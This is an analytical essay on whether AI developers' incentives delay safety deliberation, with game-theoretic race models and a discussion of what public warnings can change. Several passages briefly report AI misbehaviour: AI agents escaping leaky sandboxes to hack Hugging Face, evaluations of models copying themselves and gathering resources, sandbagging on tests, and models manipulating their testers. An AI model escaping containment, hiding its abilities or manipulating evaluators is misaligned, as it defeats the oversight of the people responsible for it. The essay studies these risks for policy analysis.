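# AI researchers' self-interest, the timing of safety discussion, and the effect of public warnings

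## The claim, and three explanations of why safety is discussed late

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) gain money, market position and scientific credit from new capabilities. They also make most of the decisions about how much danger to accept. Critics suspect that people in this position put off discussing safety until the machine is finished. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, described this habit in April 1954, at the hearing that ended in the loss of his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told the board, adding that people argue about what to do with it after the technical success. Polenberg (2002) edited the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

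AI researchers have borrowed the line. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, used to paraphrase it when people asked why he worked on something dangerous. According to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he no longer does, and consoles himself with what he calls the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work.

In context, the remark supports the critics' suspicion less clearly than the quotation does alone. Oppenheimer was explaining why, in late 1949, a committee of scientific advisers he chaired had opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet had. The advisers put the odds of success at better than even and objected anyway. He said their objection was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be ...". These scientists had therefore discussed the danger early. But Oppenheimer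 doubted that their 1949 report would have had the same tone if they had known of the better design ideas that emerged by 1951. He added that the moral and political questions never came up again in the committee's later reports.

In this part of the testimony he mentions the appeal of a good design and his judgement, made in hindsight, that keeping the weapon out of Soviet hands was probably hopeless from the start. He does not mention money. In this case technical success ended a safety discussion that had already begun, which is a different failure from postponing one.

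### The two claims

One claim is that safety deliberation comes later than it otherwise would, often after the system exists, because the people who build AI stand to gain from building it. Safety deliberation means discussion of a system's possible harms that could change whether, when or how a developer builds or releases it. This excludes non-binding statements of principles and seminars that no decision-maker attends.

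The other claim is that warnings by prominent people can make up for the delay. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of doubts about AI danger, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) relays a version of this claim. He recommends that people explaining the risk to general audiences cite credible figures who have spoken about it, such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates. A current example is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and whose warning CBS News ran in November 2026 under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The claim holds only if such a warning changes some decision that the developers' interests would otherwise have settled, so press coverage alone is too weak a test.

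Both claims appear together in an essay by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. The essay describes two open letters from 2023. In one, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. In the other, more than 350 executives and engineers, including the heads of three leading AI companies, called the risk of extinction a global priority. Less than two years later, the same companies were in a "breakneck race", which the essay attributes to incentives. That may well be right, but there is no comparison case to show how the race would have gone without the letters.

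These incentives can be commercial or reputational. A commercial incentive is a gain in pay, share value, revenue or investment that depends on building or releasing a system. Ethics Unwrapped retells a story from the journalist Andrew Marantz about a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. When someone asked how he could keep building it, he answered that in the meantime he got a nice house and car. A reputational incentive is a gain in standing, such as credit for being first. A researcher close to the next great model who stops for six months may see a rival announce it. Researchers can also gain standing by being known as careful, and the phrase "race to the top", favoured by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reflects the hope that they will.

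Either kind of gain can create a conflict of interest, in which someone who must judge a risk gains from one of the possible answers. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a clear example. As the mathematician Olle Häggström describes it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous ability in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting without supervision. OpenAI grades the results from low to critical and sets the rules for which grades permit release, even though it earns more from a low grade.

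People with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe what they say, even if self-interest has biased their judgment. Yampolskiy does not distinguish this bias from lying. He compares the AI industry with oil companies that dismissed public concern about the climate "despite knowing better", which is lying, and a few lines later quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, which is bias. Leaked memos can expose a lie if they contradict the public statement, but they cannot expose this kind of bias, because a biased person says the same thing in private.

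The start-up employee with the house and car fits neither description. He held a grim view, said so, and kept the job. Much the same is true of the people at the top. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Incentives can evidently change what people do without changing what they believe or even what they say.

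### Five moments that could count as "before"

"Before the technology exists" is vaguer than it sounds. There are at least five moments in the life of an AI system at which a developer can discuss safety:

1. When researchers choose a direction. The hydrogen bomb advisers of 1949 stood at this point. Stopping is cheapest here, and knowledge of the eventual product is thinnest.
2. At training, the long computation that turns a design and a mass of data into a working model. The request for a six-month pause in 2023 was aimed at this stage or earlier.
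3. When the company first uses the model internally, including for tests.
4. At release to customers or the public.
5. After an incident has shown the danger.

A safety discussion held before a model's release can still come after the first risk. Companies usually describe their safety tests as coming before deployment, but Häggström, following the evaluation group METR, points out that testers must have the model to test it. If the danger is that the model manipulates people, the testers are the first people exposed to it.

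OpenAI discussed safety early by one measure and late by another. According to Häggström, its founders set it up partly because they did not trust the rival laboratory DeepMind to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for everyone's benefit. That deliberation took place before OpenAI had any product. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 discussed whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, which OpenAI considered after training the model but before releasing it. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet do so, said that further research was needed, and released it. The Preparedness Framework followed that December. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI listed sandbagging, where a model hides its ability during a test, among the things it still hoped to develop ways to test for.

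In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such agents, calling them "leaky and horribly designed" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If he is right, OpenAI had thought about superintelligence a decade before it had thought hard enough about containment. Defenders can accurately cite the company's founding and critics can accurately cite the breach, so any comparison between companies, or between AI and other sciences, has to look at each at the same stage.

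### Incentives

Yampolskiy gives the most direct version of the view that self-interest causes the delay. He argues that AI researchers' careers, reputations, funding, prestige and stock options depend on unobstructed development, which makes it hard for them to accept that their product may be unsafe and may need outside review. He thinks they also fear, reasonably, that a first concession will lead to others, with extra safety work slowing them down and making them less competitive, and perhaps a moratorium after that.

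After he and a co-author wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers got in touch to express concern about how such a publication could affect the field's development and funding. If the episode is typical, money and standing discourage discussion at the earliest of the five moments. But this is his only first-hand evidence, he does not name the researchers, and the rest of his case relies on analogy with tobacco and oil.

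A deeper weakness is Yampolskiy's claim that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If that is true, every informed doubter must have faulty judgement, and informed doubt could never count against the theory. To his credit, he declares his own stake, since safety researchers gain when their field flourishes.

Häggström says the companies' leaders can't be unaware of the danger, given how often they have spoken of it. He suggests four motives, but warns that speculating about other people's psychology is "fraught". One is the thought that if we don't do it, someone else will. Another is the belief within a company that humanity is better off if that company builds superintelligence first. He also suspects a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and points to short-term company and market incentives.

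Only the last of these is strictly a commercial incentive. The belief that "someone else will" can motivate a person with nothing to gain, as Hinton's consolation suggests. Believing that one's own company is the safest developer may be bias or a considered view, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Häggström thinks all four motives contribute, so his list only partly supports the incentive explanation and allows for developers who race without being especially selfish.

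### Ignorance

Another explanation for the delay is that nobody can usefully discuss a machine's safety before it exists. David Collingridge gave the standard account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control early, when its effects are hardest to know. By the time people know the effects, the technology is embedded in the economy, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Developers would face this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, even if they had no financial interest in the technology.

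LeCun has made the AI version of the argument for years. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since neither had been invented yet, TechSpot reported. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a summary of his views, gives a fuller version. He argues, roughly, that safety is a property of a particular design, and no credible design for human-level AI exists. Once one does, engineers will make it safe by iterative refinement, as they did with cars and airliners. Mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He concludes that the discussion is premature.

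The argument depends mainly on engineers learning from their mistakes, which they can do only if they survive them. When LeCun made the aviation comparison in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's airline safety. He would presumably reply that the world got safe air travel in exchange. In the same interview he accepts that this trade-off isn't available to someone who thinks the risk is existential, but he calls that belief a big jump. The disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst early failure could be, and we can't settle that by analogy with jets.

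Yampolskiy considers the objection that safety work is impossible without a superintelligent machine to experiment on, and answers by pointing to the many papers that he and others have published. This reply is weak, because the papers show that people can write about safety early but not whether the work will apply to the systems that eventually arrive. LeCun himself gives a better reply. He told TIME that designers should hard-wire objectives into future AI so that it cannot, by construction, produce an output that breaks its guardrails. This is a safety proposal for a machine nobody has built, and it belongs to the first of the five moments.

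Collingridge's dilemma doesn't favour waiting either. LeCun's argument relies on the half about having too little knowledge early on, but leaves out the half about losing control later. Someone who accepts both might well try to act early, despite poor information, or to keep a design easy to change.

### Sincere judgement

Many developers may have considered the danger and honestly concluded that it is small or worth accepting. LeCun fits this explanation too. He told TIME that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unconnected, and that dominance is a trait of hierarchical social species. He gave orangutans as an example of a smart animal with no wish to dominate. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI down. He said that progress comes gradually across many fields and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean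 report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This differs from his 2023 comparison, which used the jet as an example of a machine that nobody could yet make safe.

His comments on the Hugging Face breach suggest the same thing. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. This defends the technology but weakens the ignorance explanation. If people elsewhere already knew how to build a sound sandbox, then that knowledge was available to OpenAI before the incident, and something other than the novelty of AI kept the company from using it.

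The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has stated most frankly the view that the risk is real and worth taking. He proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

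Häggström declines to name a figure of his own, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in the double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th. The arithmetic is correct, but it is an objection to misusing Aaronson's figure more than to the figure itself, because Aaronson was setting a limit for AI development as a whole. Someone who accepts such a limit could discuss the danger thoroughly at the outset and still build, which would look like neglect to an outsider who saw only the building.

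A self-serving judgement feels the same as a sincere one to the person making it, but a sincere one would survive losing the stake. LeCun has been unusually open about this. He told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", though he added that it also let him see that people's motives there were not what outsiders imagine. He has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, and in June 2026 Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was raising $1 billion for it. His opinion did not change when he moved, but he went from one large stake in AI development to another, so the move is a weak test of whether his opinion depends on having one.

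### What would tell them apart

In all three explanations, safety is often discussed late, but they differ on who is late, what would prompt earlier discussion, and what effect a famous person's warning can have.

| Explanation | Who discusses safety late | What brings the discussion forward | Effect to expect from a prominent warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | People with a stake; equally informed people without one start earlier | A change in what developers gain or lose, with no new knowledge needed | Little, unless it costs developers customers, staff, investment or political favour |
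| Ignorance | Everyone, with or without a stake | A prototype, a working system or an incident to study | Attention, but few usable measures until there is something to examine |
| Sincere judgement | People who think the risk low, whatever their stake; others may discuss it early and decide to go ahead | New evidence or a better argument | A change of mind, if the speaker brings reasons the listeners had not weighed |

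The ignorance explanation also predicts that early discussions will mostly miss the dangers that later turn up. If scientists in some field foresaw the main hazards years ahead and had workable precautions available, ignorance cannot fully explain why safety was discussed late in that field. The incentive explanation predicts that developers will cut deliberation short when a rival draws close, even though the rival's progress gives them no new information about whether their own system is safe.

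Public warnings from company leaders are harder to explain by incentives. LeCun told Forlini that Altman and Amodei's talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, a simple commercial motive would have kept both men quiet. Anyone defending the incentive explanation then needs independent evidence that they gain in some other way, perhaps in reputation for candour or care, because otherwise both silence and alarm would count as proof of self-interest.

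The most telling test is whether views follow the speaker's stake when knowledge is equal, because only the incentive explanation predicts that they will. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who all helped to invent the technology, offer only a limited test. LeCun, who went from Meta to his own AI company, is the only one of the three who dismisses the danger, whereas Hinton gave his warning as he left Google. But LeCun says he and Hinton disagree because Hinton thinks today's language models are smarter than LeCun does. That is a technical disagreement, and three people are too few to separate its effect from that of financial stake.

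Larger samples have a selection problem. People who think AI is safe are more willing to take jobs building it, and people who think it dangerous are more willing to take jobs studying the danger. Views would therefore line up with salaries on both sides even if no salary had ever changed anyone's mind. LeCun complains that many in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and Yampolskiy concedes part of the point in his declaration of interest. To avoid the selection problem, researchers would need to study people whose stake changes while their knowledge stays the same, or run an experiment that randomly assigns who has a stake.

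## What models of competition predict

Game theorists can model developers who all have the same knowledge of a danger and vary only what each one stands to gain, which is hard to do with real researchers. If the developers in such a model still take risks that they would all rather avoid, then self-interest alone is enough to produce a race, without ignorance or misplaced optimism. This result would not show that self-interest caused a race at any actual company.

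The models all look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs each decide whether to go fast or be careful. The prize is worth 100. A lab that is faster than its rival takes all of it, and labs that go at the same speed split it. Each fast lab adds an independent chance *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With *p* at 0.2, a lab can expect these payoffs:

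| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | 0 |
| Go fast | 80 | 32 |

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each lab that goes fast has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each expects 50. If only one goes fast, it expects 80 and the careful lab gets 0. If both go fast, there is a 64% chance that neither causes a disaster, so each expects 64% of half the prize, or 32. Each lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast, accept a 36% risk of disaster, and expect 32 instead of 50. This prisoner's dilemma arises without either lab misjudging the risk, so discussing the danger and agreeing on every number would not change either lab's best choice.

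If *p* rises to 0.6, a lab that goes fast alone expects 40, less than the 50 it gets by matching a careful rival. Against a fast rival, a careful lab still earns nothing, while a fast one expects 8. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each lab would choose to be careful if it could rely on the other to do the same. The change comes at *p* = 0.5, above which a lone fast lab expects less than 50.

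The size of the winner's advantage matters as much as the danger. If *p* is again 0.2 but the faster lab gets 55 and the slower one 45, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, although the technology is as dangerous as before. It can expect 50 rather than 44 against a careful rival, and 36 rather than 32 against a fast one. At this level of risk, being fast is always better only when the leader's share exceeds 62.5. Being careful is always better when that share is below 60, and between 60 and 62.5 there are two equilibria.

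People disagree about which of these games the real labs are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for an American race against China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans at every mental task. In their reconstruction, the race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They reject this case because they think racing makes sense only if the opponent is certain to race, whereas each side can influence whether the other does.

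The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when a developer with a restrained rival prefers restraint. If mutual restraint is worth zero, winning is worth *W* and disaster is a loss of *D*, the probability of disaster must exceed *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the essay concludes that, by their own estimates, they should be able to agree on restraint. One reader objected that the head of a lab may see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make *W* very large.

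The two-lab example also depends heavily on how bad the people in charge think a disaster would be for them, which is hard for outsiders to judge. The example gives disaster a payoff of zero, which is a mild assumption. If each lab instead counts disaster as a loss of more than 150, then even at *p* = 0.2 a lab no longer gains by going fast against a careful rival. If the loss is above 200, caution is best whatever the rival does.

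### More teams, and better-informed ones

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), published as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

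A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill affects who wins more than corner-cutting does.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only in the 1-in-*n* case where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

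If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore lowers its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. This makes the incentive explanation's prediction exact, since the leader gives up safety only because a rival is close.

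Working through the formulas for maximum enmity and *µ* = 2 gives the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its AI would be if it did, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same. Extra teams also tend to narrow the gap between the leading teams. Knowledge raises the danger because weak teams learn that they need to gamble and leaders learn that a rival is right behind them. Lower enmity reduces the danger a good deal. If *e* falls to one half, the danger with two teams and full knowledge drops from 42% to 23%.

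Armstrong and colleagues point out two exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race slightly safer. For example, with *e* at one half and *µ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

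Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar view of market structure with a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves the whole industry towards speed. They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

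### Labs that can watch and respond

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, whereas real labs adjust their pace as they go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) accounts for this by letting two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is lower than a firm's top speed.

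There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, which is the rate at which such a disaster occurs, never falls and usually rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

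The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms go at full speed forever. In pacing, they advance together at the speed of the threshold, and a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the real, changing one:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
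|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

Each cutoff is the extra profit growth a firm gets from racing. A firm that races gains capability faster than one that paces, by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and when the hazard is smaller than that, both firms would rather race together than pace together. If a firm's rival will race no matter what, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The firm is better off slowing down alone only when the hazard is larger than this.

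Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races straight away. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the two firms racing, even though both would prefer to pace.

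In this model, no range of hazard reproduces the prisoner's dilemma of the two-lab example, where both labs prefer pacing but can't sustain it. Whenever both firms prefer pacing, they can sustain it, because each can see the other speed up and respond by racing. At low hazard the firms don't want to pace, and their race is a problem mainly for everyone else, since the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. According to the paper, firms would pace more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

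Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But pacing works only if the firms haven't already gone too far past the threshold. Once they have, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still facing the existing danger. This matters for the claim that safety discussion comes too late, because in this model a late start can rule out pacing that was possible earlier, even if the firms' preferences never change.

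Secrecy makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as when a lab uses a new system internally for months before releasing it. A firm can then race unseen during the delay and build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is low, survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, and survives only a short delay if the hazard is in between. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded outside evaluator such as METR.

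This result does not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge of rivals raised the danger, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, chance determines how capable each team is, and a team that learns its rival's capability can use the information only to decide, once, how much safety to give up. In the newer model, a firm's capability reflects how fast it has gone, so a rival that sees it can tell whether the firm has kept to the slower pace and still has time to respond.

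The newer model seems closer to the present industry, in which labs release systems every few months and watch one another closely. The older model may better describe a final sprint, if some last step would decide the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) predicts both effects within one race. In its account, reliable monitoring calms the early stages, when each side can see that the other is far from the finish. Near the end, a lagging side may see through monitoring that it is about to lose, and this may push it to deploy an unsafe system first.

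A firm can also see what its rival does without trusting it. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that neither firm is sure the other would ever stop. They study a case where both would stop immediately if each knew the other would. With low trust, the firms always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can even do harm at intermediate trust, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

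### How much speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much difference a race makes, which a proof that a race can happen doesn't show. In the model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field.

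| | Share of computing spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule is the shared pace that would earn the labs the most in total. A share of 0.06% is close to a halt, but the labs still finish in under six years because their total computing power doubles every six months.

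Gan identifies two reasons why racing labs go so much faster than this. The first is the hazard externality, in which a lab's extra speed endangers all three labs but the lab counts only the threat to its own stake. It therefore ignores two-thirds of the harm it does even within the industry. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three are level. This gain comes at the other labs' expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the hurry.

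Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Under the common rule, a 0.25% reduction is enough, which matches the rate at which the labs discount future profits. A racing lab requires 8.3%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

Racing carries a higher risk of catastrophe than the common rule because of both the contest and the hazard externality, and the contest's share of that gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes 39%, for an average of 65%. The causes reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the hazard is more tempted by any reward for speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20%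 and 44%.

One lab's restraint achieves fairly little. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals ease off from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. It is somewhat reassuring that the rivals slow down, because defenders of racing often assume rivals would speed up. Gan shows that either response is possible, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

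Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to 54%. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it covers safety controls but lets each company set its own speed. Publishing all capability research in full and immediately would help more, because no lab could get ahead. Gan concedes that real publication is partial and delayed, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

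These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces this figure. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely builds in the contest's dominance at the margin.

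The fit fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. The labs still race in both cases. If the period is shorter and the contest keeps its original strength, they race at the maximum possible speed. If the risk is very low, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push them past the 50% share. The direction of the result therefore seems fairly robust, but the figures of 18 and 69 months are not reliable forecasts.

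### What talk could change

None of these models includes public warnings by scientists, such as open letters or alarming interviews, so any claim about what warnings do is an inference from how the games work. Warnings might help labs settle on the better of two equilibria, or they might lead labs to believe they face a greater risk.

Most public statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. Game theorists think such talk can still be useful. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the theory that listeners may ignore cheap talk as babble, but that it can carry information when the parties' interests are aligned enough, and a speaker's reputation can make it credible. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites the economist Joseph Farrell's finding that talk can help players choose among several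 equilibria, with the stag hunt as the standard case.

In the two-lab example at *p* = 0.2, a promise to be careful is worthless. Each lab wants its rival to be careful but intends to go fast itself, so each would make the promise and break it. At *p* = 0.6 the promise has some value, because if the rival believes it and is careful, the lab does better by keeping its word (50) than by breaking it (40). The promise still doesn't prove that the lab will be careful, since a lab that intended to go fast would also prefer a careful rival (40 against 8).

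A lab doesn't need proof that its rival will be careful before being careful itself, and it needs less trust when both labs believe the technology is more dangerous. At *p* = 0.6, a lab should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will be too. At *p* = 0.8, a 6% chance is enough.

The heads of two leading labs sound like players in a stag hunt, who prefer to cooperate if the others will. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both men meant it, repeating these statements in public could help. But a lab head who only hoped that the others would slow down would also have good reason to make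 them.

A costly signal can settle such doubts only if an insincere lab would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being believed. Making the signal costly doesn't guarantee this. A lab that believes *p* is 0.6 and sincerely wants both sides to be careful gains 42 from being believed, the difference between 50 and 8. A lab that believes *p* is 0.2 and plans to exploit its rival's caution gains 48, the difference between 80 and 32. The insincere lab would therefore accept a larger loss to send the signal than the sincere lab would.

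An action can distinguish a careful lab from a racing one if it burdens the careful lab little and the racing lab a lot. Examples are letting inspectors in or posting a deposit that the lab loses if it speeds up. At *p* = 0.2, a guaranteed loss of more than 32 for speeding up would make caution the depositor's best choice whatever its rival did. Tan proposes deposits of this kind, which a developer would forfeit by deploying a system without independent safety certification. In Tan's model, the ideal deposit is twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. No company could post that much, but smaller deposits would still discourage early deployment.

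Warnings could also persuade developers that the danger is greater than they thought. If both labs come to believe that *p* is 0.6 rather than 0.2, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt and caution becomes possible. Persuading only one of them achieves nothing in this example, because the unconvinced lab goes fast and the convinced one, which still prefers 8 to 0, does the same. Sincere executives in that position would speak gravely about extinction while building as quickly as they can, though this may seem hypocritical. Even if a warning convinces both labs, each needs some confidence that the other has changed its mind before it will choose caution.

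Tan goes further and argues that fear of a catastrophe won't slow a race. In that model, two players compete to deploy AGI first, and the winner gets nearly everything. A failed deployment ruins both. Because the leader and the follower expect the same loss from ruin, that loss doesn't affect a player's choice between the two positions, and the player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, and the range of cases where this happens grows with the size of the catastrophe.

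Competition becomes more dangerous when a lab believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because the lab will then deploy for a smaller prize. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and a lab gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe. Ignoring catastrophe, it would deploy once the prize reached 20. If it gives its rival's system only a 40% chance, and catastrophe would cost it 50, it would deploy at a prize of 10. A warning or a frightening accident that raised its estimate of the cost of catastrophe would make it hurry, because it would have more reason to keep the rival from going first.

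The size of the disaster cancels out only if we assume that somebody will soon deploy regardless. Tan's player compares going first with going second, but never with both players holding back. In the two-lab example, each fast lab adds its own risk, so restraint by one makes both safer, and the size of the disaster does affect the choice. Warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be should therefore affect developers who think stopping is possible more than those who share Hinton's "normal excuse" that somebody else would do the work anyway.

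A warning might also influence people outside the game. If it led a government to impose liability, or to divide the winnings so that the leader got 55 instead of 100, the labs' interests would change even if the warning persuaded no one at a lab.

### What the models leave out

These models treat a company as a single decision-maker. Fudenberg and Koh state that their players are firms that maximise profits. The models leave out engineers with share options, scientists who want credit for a discovery and employees who might resign over safety. They also leave out any reputational gain from being known as careful, unless it is counted as part of the prize. Going fast is less attractive than in these models if talented staff prefer to work for cautious labs, and more attractive if they prefer to work on the most powerful system.

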